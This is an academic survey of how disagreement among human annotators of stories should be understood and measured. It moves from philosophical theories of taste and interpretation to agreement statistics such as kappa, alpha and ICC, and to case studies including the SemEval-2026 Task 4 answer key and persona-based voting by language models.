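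Hume's critics complain that his standard is circular, since he seems to define good art by the verdict of good judges and good judges by their approval of good art. He can avoid this by identifying the judges through their five qualities, but then we need to judge whether someone's perception is delicate enough, and the circularity returns. In *Not Circular*, Windsor (2023) defends Hume by arguing that he gives a way of identifying good art that doesn't depend on the judges.

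Scholars also disagree about whether the judges would all reach the same verdict. Some believe Hume meant ideal critics who never disagree. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume’s Standard of Taste* (2024) proposes instead that the judges' verdicts form the standard because they include blameless differences. If that is right, even Hume's best judges could disagree, with some giving Anna's scores and others Ben's.

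Immanuel Kant gives a stricter answer, at least for beauty. If Anna says only that she enjoys plain prose, she is reporting what is agreeable to her, and Ben can enjoy ornate prose without contradicting her. But someone who calls a thing beautiful "expects the very same satisfaction of others" (Kant, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Aesthetic Judgment*). If Anna calls the plain story more beautiful and Ben calls the ornate one more beautiful, each demands the other's agreement, and they can't both be entitled to it.

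Kant denied that either Anna or Ben could prove the point, because judgements of taste do not rest on definite concepts from which a proof could start. He still thought it made sense to argue about them. Asking more readers would not settle the matter either, because, as Encyclopedia.com's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains, Kant held that other people's agreement is logically irrelevant to whether a judgement of taste is right. On his view, readers who answer "How beautiful is this story?" on a rating form make a different kind of claim from readers who answer "How much did you enjoy it?"

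### Faultless disagreement

Most people would probably say that Anna and Ben disagree and that neither has made a mistake. Kölbel, in *Faultless Disagreement*, gives this idea an exact definition. A faultless disagreement occurs when one person believes a proposition p, another believes not-p, and neither has made a mistake. He then presents a short proof that this is impossible. Let p be "the plain story is better":

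1. Anna believes p, and Ben believes not-p.
2. If p, then Ben believes something untrue, so Ben has made a mistake.
3. If not-p, then Anna believes something untrue, so Anna has made a mistake.
4. Either way, one of them has made a mistake.

The proof uses ordinary logic and two assumptions: that "it is true that p" is equivalent to "p", and that believing something untrue is a mistake. Anyone who thinks Anna and Ben are both faultless has to reject part of that logic or one of the assumptions, or describe the case differently.

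One option is to deny that Anna and Ben disagree. Perhaps Anna means only that she prefers the plain story, and Ben that he prefers the ornate one, so both statements are true. Kölbel objects that we need to distinguish believing that a story is better from believing that we prefer it. Suppose Anna rereads both stories on Wednesday and changes her mind. She would say that she was wrong on Monday to think the plain story better, although she did prefer it then. She couldn't say that if the two beliefs were the same.

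One could also accept that one of them holds a false belief but deny that this person is to blame. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it means that someone can have all the relevant evidence, reason perfectly, and still believe something false. If the evidence didn't settle the question, a flawless thinker should have suspended judgment.

His own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective. Just as "it is raining" can be true on Monday and false on Tuesday, "the plain story is better" can be true from Anna's perspective and false from Ben's. It is a mistake to believe something that is false from your own perspective, and neither Anna nor Ben does.

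Kölbel limits this tolerance to some subjects. When we learn a language, we learn that two people who disagree about how many chairs are in a room can't both be right. We also learn that a teacher who dislikes chocolate ice cream will let a pupil call it delicious. Kölbel calls beliefs like the pupil's discretionary.

Beliefs about a story's quality may not be as discretionary as beliefs about ice cream. Kölbel agrees with the philosopher Huw Price that people argue largely because they presume one side is mistaken. Readers do argue about prose, and Ben may persuade Anna that an image she had dismissed as decoration prepares for the ending. Their disagreement is probably only partly discretionary, and a single overall score cannot separate that part from the rest.

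Not everyone accepts that apparent faultless disagreement leads to relativism. Schafer (2011), in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism*, argues that faultless disagreement about matters of taste is compatible with realism. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, argues that in at least some cases one person believes something false even though both have followed the norms for forming beliefs. If this is true of Anna and Ben, there is a correct answer, but a dataset builder would still have no grounds for treating either of them as a bad annotator.

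Premise 3 seems most secure for preferences between styles of similar merit, and weak for comparisons like Ogilby and Milton.

### Why it doesn't follow that any answer will do

People who deny that a question has a single correct answer may mean one of three things. They may mean that several answers are right, as Kölbel would say of Anna's and Ben's verdicts. They may mean that no answer is right because the question isn't one of truth, which is Margolis's view of interpretation. Or they may mean that any answer will do.

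The argument at the start of this section supports only the first two. Suppose a question about a story has ten possible answers, and none is uniquely correct. Two could be correct and the other eight wrong. It could also be that none is correct, but some might still have much better support than others. Any answer would do only if all ten were equally acceptable, and the premises don't imply that.

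Pluralists still reject many interpretations and judgements. Goldman (1998), in *Incompatible interpretations*, accepts two irreconcilable readings of Iago's aria in Verdi's opera *Otello*, but says that a light-hearted, humorous performance would be clearly inappropriate. Margolis requires an interpretation to fit the features of the work that anyone can describe. Kölbel points out that even a judgement of taste can be mistaken, for example if someone compares two actresses after forgetting what one of them looked like. Moderate intentionalists, who give the author a large say in what a work means, would still reject a claim by Agatha Christie that Hercule Poirot was a Martian in disguise. Nothing in the novels strictly rules this out, but it has too little to do with the rest of the stories.

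Test builders can set similar limits, as Foster and colleagues do with their model answers. Hershcovich and colleagues would show several human answers as examples and leave room for more, but would check any unexpected reading against the text and the task. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, asks for defensible alternatives, along with the passages that support them and the assumptions behind them. It would be hard to find a passage in James to support the claim that the housekeeper invented the ghosts to frighten the governess.

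### What a majority vote measures

Researchers who evaluate stories can question majority labels without settling the dispute between monists and pluralists, because even if a question has a right answer, a majority vote may not measure it.

A vote finds the right answer reliably only under certain conditions. Suppose five annotators vote independently on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. If a trap in the question lowers each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 32% of the time. Adding annotators then lowers the figure further, to about 15% with 25 of them. Defoe's pamphlet was such a trap, and a poll of its first readers might well have labelled it sincere.

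Every theory on which there is a right answer also gives a reason to doubt that a majority vote of annotators will find it. Hirsch held that the answer depends on what the author intended, which most annotators may guess wrong. Hypothetical intentionalists hold that it depends on an audience that knows the author's public circumstances, and a crowd worker may not know them. Hume thought that few people are qualified to judge, and Kant thought that other people's agreement had no bearing on whether a judgment is right.

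In a story Hume borrows from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a large barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a trace of leather and the other a trace of iron. The company ridicules them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The two tasters had disagreed, but each was right about part of what was there, and the majority had noticed nothing. A majority vote would have been wrong, and so would a rule that discarded the two tasters' judgments because they contradicted each other.

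Common ways of recruiting annotators could make this more likely. Munir and colleagues report that current practice is to judge annotators' suitability by their past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with others. These criteria may exclude the careful reader who notices the leather.

A majority vote still works on questions that most annotators are likely to get right, such as a character's name. On the question of the governess's sanity, a vote shows only which reading was more common among the people asked. Anyone who treats that reading as correct has to give a reason to think those people are good judges of the question.

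### Computational hermeneutics

In *Computational Hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) reject the search for a single answer more broadly. They want to use hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, to evaluate generative AI, which now produces stories, songs and other cultural works. They argue that interpretation involves three difficulties: meaning depends on context (situatedness), several valid interpretations can coexist (plurality), and interpretations naturally conflict (ambiguity).

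Kommers and colleagues illustrate situatedness with *Huckleberry Finn*, which a reader today will relate to differently from a reader in nineteenth-century America. They conclude that the meaning shifts with the frame of reference. This is persuasive if meaning includes how readers relate to a book. Hirsch would say that only the book's significance has shifted, an objection Kommers and colleagues don't address.

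To support plurality, they observe that communities understand the world through different frameworks, so one group may find a work meaningful and another offensive. They then state that multiple valid interpretations can coexist, "As is widely held in the humanities". The different frameworks show only that readers disagree, and the argument appeals to common opinion where it needs premise 3. The view may well be widely held, but Hirsch and Beardsley, who also worked in the humanities, both thought that a work usually has one correct interpretation.

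Kommers and colleagues give more of an argument for ambiguity. Drawing on Gadamer, they say that meaning arises from the interaction between a reader's background and the work, and that features of the two can be connected in so many ways that no one could compute a definitive interpretation. But a question can have a correct answer that is too hard to compute. To reach their conclusion, they need Gadamer's view that meaning is not already in the text, which they adopt without defending it against monists.

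They also group together questions of quality, ethics and interpretation, which may need separate treatment. They compare judging an AI system's output to asking whether *Anna Karenina* is a better novel than *Jane Eyre*, whether the *Tao Te Ching* recommends the right spiritual life, and whether Andy Warhol's soup cans criticised consumerism or celebrated it. A person could be a relativist about which novel is better and still think that Warhol's intention settles the question about the soup cans.

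Kommers and colleagues think that only some answers are acceptable, and they look to hermeneutics for the grounds on which an interpretation can count as legitimate. They want evaluators to judge whether a response is appropriate in its cultural setting. They recommend tests that run over several exchanges, involve people as well as models, and take account of the context of use. The paper has no experiment to show that such tests work better. The recommendations don't depend on pluralism, since even a monist who was sure that James's ghosts were real would want to know who had labelled the story and whether they had read as far as the scene at the lake.

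## What agreement scores measure

*Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives the usual reason for reporting agreement scores, which is that we can trust conclusions from labelled data only after someone has shown that the data are reliable. Labels are reliable if other annotators following the same instructions would produce much the same ones, though reliable labels can still be incorrect.

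### Raw agreement and chance

The simplest measure, raw agreement, is the percentage of items to which two annotators gave the same label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of two annotators who sort 100 remarks from conversations into statements and requests for information. The annotators agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so their raw agreement is 70%.

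Some of that agreement could be due to chance. Two people who choose at random between two labels agree half the time, and with three labels they agree a third of the time. Chance agreement is higher when one label is much more common than the other. If 95% of remarks are statements and both annotators assign labels at random in that proportion, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of remarks, so raw agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

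Cohen's kappa, a score for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The score is the agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have reached beyond chance. Cohen estimated chance agreement from how often each annotator used each label. In the example, one annotator chose "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times, so Aₑ = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54. Kappa is then 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35, half the raw figure.

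Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula for three or more annotators. For each item, we calculate the share of annotator pairs that chose the same label. Aₒ is the average of those shares, and we calculate Aₑ from all annotators' labels pooled together.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the distance between labels

Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Observed disagreement, Dₒ, is the average distance between two labels that different annotators gave to the same item. Expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the average distance between any two labels in the dataset, regardless of item. An alpha of 0, the chance level, means that two labels for the same story are, on average, as far apart as two labels picked from the whole dataset. Alpha also works when some labels are missing, so *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends it for studies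 in which each annotator sees only some of the items.

Researchers have to choose how to measure the distance between two labels. A nominal distance is 0 if the labels are the same and 1 if they differ. An interval distance, which suits numerical ratings, is the squared difference, so ratings of one and five are 16 times as far apart as ratings of four and five. An ordinal distance uses only the order of the ratings and how often annotators gave each one. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) applies all three to a small table in which four annotators label twelve items with numbers from one to five. Alpha is 0.743 with the nominal distance, 0.815 with the ordinal and 0.849 with the interval. The ordinal and interval values are higher because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring numbers.

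Choosing a distance between story labels can involve a judgement about stories. With a nominal distance, "thriller" and "western" are equally far from "crime", although most readers would think "thriller" much closer. For annotators who draw a narrative as a graph of events, Huang and Usbeck describe a distance that counts the fewest changes needed to turn one annotator's graph into another's. They suggest giving some changes more weight than others. Reversing a cause and its effect could then count for more than leaving out a minor event, but someone would have to decide how much more.

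### Four readers and ten pairs of stories

Suppose four readers each choose the better story in ten pairs. Each pair has one story in plain prose and one in ornate prose. Anna and two others always choose the plain story, and Ben always chooses the ornate one. The plain story comes first in five pairs and second in the other five, and the form records only "first" or "second". Of the 40 recorded answers, 20 are "first" and 20 are "second".

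The four readers form six pairs. For any two stories, the three readers who like plain prose agree with each other, which makes three pairs that agree, and Ben disagrees with each of them, which makes three that disagree. Observed disagreement is therefore 3/6, or 0.5.

To find the expected disagreement, we pick one of the 40 choices and then another from the remaining 39. There are 40 × 39 = 1,560 ways to do this, and in 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 of them the two choices differ. Expected disagreement is 800/1,560, or 0.513, so

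α = 1 − 0.5/0.513 ≈ 0.03

Four readers who tossed coins would also get an alpha of about 0, on average. Yet these four are perfectly consistent, and anyone who knew their tastes could predict every choice. If one of the other three shared Ben's taste, making it two against two, four of the six pairs of readers would disagree. Observed disagreement would rise to 0.667 and alpha would fall to about −0.30, even though each reader would still be consistent.

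So we can't tell from a low alpha alone whether readers were careless or had opposite standards. We can learn more by comparing the readers' separate labels. Anna and her two allies agree with each other on 100% of the pairs and with Ben on none, whereas any two coin-tossers would agree on about half. If we leave Ben out, alpha rises to 1. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) reports that Krippendorff recommended this kind of odd-man-out calculation. The researchers would still need to ask Ben why he chose as he did, because he would produce the same table whether he loves ornate prose or misread the form and marked the worse story every time.

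Alpha also depends on which labels the form records. If the form recorded "plain" or "ornate", the same choices would split 30 to 10. Expected disagreement would drop to 600/1,560, or 0.385, and alpha would be −0.30 instead of 0.03. Every pair would get three votes for "plain" and one for "ornate", so the labels wouldn't distinguish any pair from the others.

### Where the thresholds come from

In computational linguistics, researchers often treat an agreement score of 0.8 as good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta trace the 0.8 figure to a 1980 remark by Krippendorff about content analysis, in which researchers code texts by hand and look for correlations between the codes. He observed that these correlations tended to be insignificant when reliability was below 0.8. Carletta applied the rule of thumb to kappa in 1996.

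Reidsma and Carletta argue that this threshold is irrelevant when the labels are for training a model. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added errors to imitate human annotators, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. Random errors contained no pattern to learn, so the network could tolerate them even at very low kappas. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower kappas its score on test labels with the same fault was higher than its true accuracy. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8. The simulation assumes that every item has a correct label, but a model can also learn a taste that most annotators share.

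The words researchers use to describe scores don't have fixed meanings either. Guan and colleagues describe alphas of 0.77 and 0.71 for their story ratings as moderate, using a scale that classes anything under 0.67 as "not good". Other researchers use bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which "moderate" means 0.41 to 0.60, a range that is entirely "not good" on the first scale.

### Single ratings and averages

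For numerical ratings, researchers often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the stories. In *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel prefer the ICC to alpha because the ICC accounts for how far apart two ratings are. They describe alpha as all-or-nothing, which is true only when it uses the nominal distance.

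Let S be the variance between stories, meaning how much their average ratings differ. Let R be the variance among ratings of the same story, which includes differences in strictness, taste and attention. For one rating, and for the average of k ratings,

ICC(one) = S / (S + R)

ICC(average) = S / (S + R/k)

Averaging divides R by k, so a large enough group of readers will produce a high figure however much they differ, as long as S is above zero.

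Suppose 60% of readers share Anna's taste and give every plain story five and every ornate story three, while the other 40% do the reverse. In a collection with equal numbers of each, plain stories average 4.2 and ornate ones 3.8. The variance between stories is 0.04 and the variance among ratings of the same story is 0.96, so the ICC for one reader is 0.04. The ICC for the average of 100 randomly chosen readers is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0096), or about 0.81.

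That figure would pass the usual threshold. It shows that the average is repeatable, so another 100 readers would very probably also rank the plain stories higher. But it doesn't show that readers share a standard, since 40% of them hold the opposite standard from the rest and nobody gave any story a 4.2.

### When the stories are close in quality

Agreement scores also depend on which stories the researchers choose. When alpha uses a squared distance, expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset (*krippendorffsalpha*, an article on a software package for computing alpha). If the stories are all of similar quality, their ratings lie close together, so expected disagreement is small and the same differences between readers lower alpha more.

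Suppose two readers rate four stories and always differ by exactly one point.

| Stories | Ratings (first reader, second reader) | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad, two good | (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 5), (5, 4) | 1 | 5.71 | 0.825 |
| All middling | (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 4), (4, 3) | 1 | 1.14 | 0.125 |

The readers are no less careful with the second set of stories, and they don't disagree by any more.

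Readers choosing between two stories are also likely to disagree more often if the stories are close in quality. Suppose each reader independently has a 90% chance of preferring the better story when the gap is large. Two readers will then agree 82% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.64 if readers choose the first-listed and second-listed stories equally often. If the gap is small and the chance is 60%, they will agree 52% of the time and kappa will be 0.04.

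A study of generators that often write broken stories may therefore report higher agreement than one of generators that all write competently. Researchers could raise their agreement score by adding incoherent stories to the collection.

### Published figures for stories

*Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) introduced HANNA, a dataset of 1,056 stories written by people and ten older generators. Three crowd workers rated each story from one to five on six criteria. The ICCs for the average of three ratings were 0.56 for complexity, 0.48 for relevance to the prompt, 0.46 for engagement, 0.34 for empathy, 0.29 for coherence and 0.28 for surprise. The formulas above convert these to about 0.11 to 0.30 for a single rater.

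Surprisingly, agreement was lower on coherence than on engagement, which the researchers call more subjective. The estimate for coherence is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.48. *The Next Chapter* (2023) found a more expected order, with higher agreement on coherence, relatedness and logic than on fluency and interest. Agreement in that study was highest for the five-sentence stories and lowest for those of more than twenty sentences.

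Raters who disagree about single stories can still agree fairly well on which systems write better ones. For HANNA, Chhun and colleagues averaged each rater's scores for each generator and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from all raters together. The average correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings, but this figure is somewhat inflated because each rater's scores are also part of the overall average.

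Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of ICC in *Retell, Reward, Repeat*. Three annotators assessed 200 short stories in which one event had been changed and a person or a model had rewritten the ending to fit. They rated three qualities and marked the stages of the plot, which the researchers used to calculate a score for narrative structure. The ICCs were 0.67 for whether the events connected rationally, 0.64 for narrative structure, 0.58 for completeness and 0.36 for logic. These are mostly higher than HANNA's, perhaps because the questions were narrower. The researchers had also picked the 50 story openings for which three models wrote the most varied endings, which may have raised the ICCs by widening the range of quality.

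Agreement about quality isn't always low. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write better fiction and asked three professional annotators to compare its stories with those of the original model. Across 500 pairs, Fleiss's kappa for the best story overall was 0.548. All three annotators chose the same story in 70.8% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had chosen at random. All three were native English speakers with professional experience of creative writing, and their similar backgrounds may have increased agreement.

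The annotators preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. If we label each choice by model, two annotators would therefore agree by chance on nearly 60% of pairs. Chance agreement is about 50% if we instead label each choice by the story's position, which the researchers randomised, and the same choices then give a kappa of roughly 0.61.

| Study | What annotators judged | Statistic | Result |
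|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | Overall quality of 2,000 stories, five accepted ratings each | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77 and 0.71 for the two story collections |
| *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* | Six qualities of 1,056 stories, three ratings each | ICC, average of three | 0.28 to 0.56 |
| Liu and colleagues | Four qualities of 200 rewritten stories, three annotators | ICC, average of three | 0.36 to 0.67 |
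| Motwani and colleagues | Better story in 500 pairs, three annotators | Fleiss's kappa | 0.548 |

We can't rank these studies by the last column because they use different statistics and different stories. Guan and colleagues had the highest agreement scores, but they asked workers to penalise obvious faults and rejected many who misjudged the control stories. Other questions about stories have produced much lower alphas, such as 0.33 for similarity and 0.070 for psychological depth.

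### Why researchers should still calculate them

A low score can still be a sign of careless work or unclear instructions. Kraus and Kroll recommend running a small pilot study, then checking whether clearer instructions would remove each disagreement. Huang and Usbeck, who criticise the usual interpretation of agreement scores, also call for pilot studies because ambiguous guidelines lead to errors.

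A low agreement score is most informative on a question that has one answer. HANNA's workers had to write the name of the first character mentioned in each story. If many had given different names for the same story, the researchers would have had good reason to suspect that some hadn't read it.

For other questions, researchers can use a low score to decide which ratings to examine. *The Next Chapter* reports low agreement on fluency, and when the researchers looked at the ratings, they found that some workers were much stricter about grammar than others. Telling workers how much grammar should count would probably have helped. In a handbook chapter, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns like this in the data, as well as to accept or reject a set of labels.

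Clearer instructions may not resolve every disagreement. In one story that Liu and colleagues used, Evan goes to a shop to buy a bicycle but forgets his money, so he looks for something else he can afford. One annotator called this illogical because a man without money can't afford anything. Another assumed that Evan had forgotten only the large sum for the bicycle and still had his usual cash. The researchers accept that annotators often reached different but valid readings. Telling annotators to assume that Evan had no money at all would have raised agreement by ruling out a reasonable reading.

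Kraus and Kroll retell a case in which researchers seem to have focused too much on agreement between annotators. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The team achieved high agreement, but its scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

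## How disputed readings become a single label

Researchers who want to score models by accuracy need one label per item, even when annotators disagree. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* describes step by step how annotators' choices became the answer key for a competition on judging which of two stories is more like a third.

### From plot summaries to an answer key

In the anchor story of an example from the annotators' guidelines, Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds it and gives it back. In story A, Brian loses a backpack and finds it himself after an hour's search. In story B, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds it and returns it. The guidelines label B as closer to the anchor, presumably because someone else returns the lost object in both stories.

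Most of the real cases were harder. Annotators had to consider the course of action, the outcomes and the abstract theme. According to *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a paper by one of the competing teams, the guidelines stress that stories with similar themes can have opposite outcomes. Annotators had no weights to follow, so they had to decide for themselves which candidate was closer to the anchor when one shared its theme and the other shared its outcome.

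The stories were Wikipedia plot summaries of four to eight sentences. For each randomly chosen anchor story, the organisers used a story-similarity model to find the closest match, then took a second candidate from roughly the most similar two per cent. They asked two language models to choose between the candidates and kept only the triples (an anchor and its two candidates) on which the models disagreed. They used this filter because language models had done the task very well without it in a pilot, and they wanted annotators to work on difficult cases. Their agreement figures are therefore weak evidence of how often people disagree about story similarity in general.

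Twelve experienced annotators labelled 1,237 triples, with at least two annotators per triple. The first two annotators agreed on 831 triples and split on 406. For 208 of the splits, a third annotator cast the deciding vote, and these triples received the same kind of label as those on which the first two agreed. The other 198 did not enter the final dataset, which has 1,039 triples. The organisers write that roughly 83% of these rest on two annotators who agreed, but 831 is 80% of 1,039. Splits made up 33% of the labelled triples but only 20% of the final dataset.

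Before any third votes, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33, which we can reproduce from the counts. Two annotators disagreed on 406 of 1,237 triples, or 32.8%. Annotators chose the first candidate about 58% of the time, so two choices picked at random would differ 2 × 0.58 × 0.42 = 48.7% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.328/0.487 = 0.33.

The 58% figure reveals another problem. All annotators saw the two candidates of a triple in the same order, so a shared habit of choosing the first would have produced some agreement unrelated to the stories. The organisers shuffled the candidates before release so that competing systems couldn't exploit this habit, but shuffling didn't remove its effect on the labels.

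Agreement was also low among people other than these twelve. One competing team had people relabel 39 of the triples and got an alpha of 0.313, and another had people relabel 50 and got 0.32. The organisers also examined triples on which most systems' answers differed from the label. They found only highly ambiguous cases and no clear annotation errors.

In one of these, the anchor is a summary of *The Prophet*, in which Al Mustafa is about to sail home after twelve years in a foreign city and talks to its people about subjects such as love, work and death. In story A, a poor workman visiting Amsterdam asks who owns a fine house and a ship. He hears "Kannitverstan", which means "I can't understand you", and takes it for a rich man's name. When he gets the same answer at a funeral, he reflects that death comes to everyone and feels better about being poor. In story B, a successful architect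 feels uneasy, leaves his wife and child, and explores Santiago's heritage with a young history professor. The label is B, and only eight systems chose it. A reader could defend B because both men leave a settled life, or A because both stories use a stranger in a foreign city to reflect on life and death.

### How the organisers estimated the labels' accuracy

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often each annotator is wrong when nobody knows the right answers. The analyst starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. The analyst then works out the answers again, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

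*SemEval-2026 Task 4* used a much simpler version, which assumed that all annotators were equally accurate and all triples equally hard, but allowed for a tendency to choose the first candidate. It estimated that each annotator chose the true answer 78% of the time.

Most of this estimate comes from the agreement rate. If two annotators each have a probability p of being right, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

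p² + (1 − p)² = 831/1,237 ≈ 0.67

This gives a p of about 0.79, and allowing for the habit lowers it slightly. When two annotators agree, the chance that both are right is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which the organisers put at almost 92%. When the first two split, their votes cancel out, so the label is only as accurate as the third annotator, at 78%. The average over all 1,039 labels is

(831 × 0.92 + 208 × 0.78) / 1,039 ≈ 0.89

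The organisers call 89% an upper bound because their assumptions do not fully hold.

They also describe the winning system, which scored 78%, as roughly on par with an individual annotator. But the annotators' 78% estimates how often they matched the unknown true answers, while the system's 78% is how often it matched the released labels, some of which are wrong. A new annotator who was right 78% of the time would match those labels only about 0.78 × 0.89 + 0.22 × 0.11 = 72% of the time. The winner therefore probably predicted the released labels better than a typical reader would. Similarly, when the winning team had people label the 39 triples again, language models agreed with the official labels more often than those people did.

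### Other explanations of the same agreement rate

The estimate assumes that every triple has a true answer. Suppose instead that none does, and that for each triple 79% of readers prefer one candidate and 21% prefer the other. Two randomly chosen readers will both be in the majority 62% of the time and both in the minority 4% of the time, so they will agree about 67% of the time. The formula is the same, but p is now the share of readers who hold the majority view.

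The 89% would then be the share of labels that match the more popular choice, and about one reader in five would disagree with that choice on any given triple without being mistaken. Adding annotators wouldn't help us choose between the two explanations, because with 25 annotators per triple the majority would almost always choose the answer that 79% of annotators give, whether it was true or just popular.

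Two readers would also agree on 67% of the triples if everyone agreed on 34% of them and tossed a coin for the rest, because the coin tosses would match half the time and add another 33%. About 406 of the 831 agreements would then be coincidences. Together with the 208 triples settled by a third vote, this would make 59% of the final labels no better than coin tosses. The competition results count against this extreme case, because no system could then expect to score much above 70%. Some mixture of easy, hard and evenly balanced triples is still more plausible than the assumption that all are equally hard.

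| Explanation | Two readers agree | Typical vote of ten readers | One reader, asked twice, agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true answer, which each reader finds 79% of the time, with random slips | 67% | About 8 to 2 | 67% |
| No true answer, and 79% of readers steadily prefer one story | 67% | About 8 to 2 | 100% |
| A third of triples are obvious, and readers toss a coin for the rest | 67% | 10 to 0, or about 5 to 5 | 67% |

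The organisers had only the kind of data in the second column. They acknowledge that the idea of true labels does not fully capture the ambiguity of the task, and say that future work should prioritise human label variation.

### Thirty-one artificial readers

If some of the labels record only the more popular reading, a system that reads differently could score lower. To investigate this, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, wrote 31 personas, short instructions telling a language model what kind of reader to be. Eighteen were "practitioners", such as a literary critic, a data scientist and a feminist literary critic, and thirteen were "lay people", such as a nurse, a taxi driver and a sixteenth-century pirate. Three openly available models each played every persona, and the personas voted on which candidate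 was closer to the anchor.

Their competition entry scored 70.5% on the 400 test triples. It used eight combinations of persona and model that had together scored 82% on the 200 development triples, which teams could use to build their systems. A simple majority vote of all the personas scored 70.25% on the test, one triple fewer, so selecting the eight combinations gained almost nothing.

The best single persona on the development triples was a tour guide, at 67.7%. The three lowest were the feminist literary critic (63.6%), the postcolonial critic (64.3%) and the gender perspective analyst (64.4%). The gap between first and last is about eight triples in 200. Practitioners scored slightly lower than lay people individually but slightly higher as a group (76.0% against 75.3%), because they erred on different triples from one another more often than lay people did.

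Upravitelev and colleagues then collected the words and phrases typical of the two gender-focused personas and checked how other personas scored when they used them. Their scores were mostly lower. For example, other practitioners' answers matched the label 56.5% of the time when they included the word "female" and 66.6% of the time when they didn't.

The paper offers two explanations. Attention to gender may be a poor guide to the kind of similarity annotators were judging, even if it produces a plausible reading of each story. Or the personas may have found valid similarities that the answer key leaves out.

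The results don't show which is right, and the pattern is weak. Among the other practitioners, the strongest correlation between a term and accuracy was −0.046, so the term accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in correctness. The correlation is so small partly because "female" appeared in few answers. The ten-point gap is larger, but it may come from the stories. Each persona answered each triple several times, so a few difficult triples about women could have produced many wrong answers containing the same words. The phrase "experiences husband" occurred in 28 answers from these personas, all of them wrong, and these probably came from only a few stories. Upravitelev and colleagues acknowledge that such terms may be associated with particular kinds of story without causing the errors. They also warn against drawing conclusions about the annotators' backgrounds. The scores also don't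 show how human feminist critics would have judged the triples, since a one-sentence instruction is a poor substitute for training in criticism.

In another of their results, at least one of the 31 personas chose the labelled answer on 97% to almost 100% of triples, depending on the model. This is less impressive than it sounds, because each triple had only two possible answers, so whenever any two personas disagreed, one of them had to match the label. If all 31 had guessed at random, at least one would have matched the label on practically every triple.

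### Asking the same reader again

Asking the same person twice should help distinguish different readings from random slips, as the last column of the table shows. A reader who cares most about outcomes should choose the same story next month, but one who clicked carelessly might not. The organisers of the competition report no such repeat labels, but Upravitelev and colleagues put each question to every persona ten times. On average, 82% of a persona's answers to a triple matched its most common answer; the lowest possible figure is 50%. Some of the disagreement between personas was therefore random variation, which could have looked like a difference of viewpoint if each persona had answered only once.

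Asking annotators the same question again does not catch every mistake, because they may remember their earlier answer, and someone who misunderstood the instructions will probably misunderstand them again. To catch these errors, researchers need to know why annotators chose their labels.

### Checking the reasons

In the lost-purse example, suppose three annotators choose story A for different reasons, which the label alone would not distinguish. The first writes that both owners find the object themselves, which misreads the anchor, where Dan finds Anna's purse. The second writes that a purse is like a backpack, which is true but breaks the rule against comparing concrete details. The third writes that both owners search hard for something they need, which is at least a relevant reason.

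Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset around this idea in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 natural language inference items, deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the reasons, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if every annotator who had chosen it now rejected their own reason.

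One item states that newspaper preprints might cost as little as five or six cents each and asks whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the text neither implies nor contradicts this because it gives no maximum price, and everyone accepted their reasons. A third thought that it followed but later rejected that answer, as did the other three. The fourth saw a contradiction because the text says cents, not dollars, but later withdrew that label even though two colleagues found the reason convincing.

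By this test, 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) had at least one label error. Removing the errors lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50 and raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Some items still had more than one label, and annotators still disagreed about reasons that their authors had reconsidered and kept.

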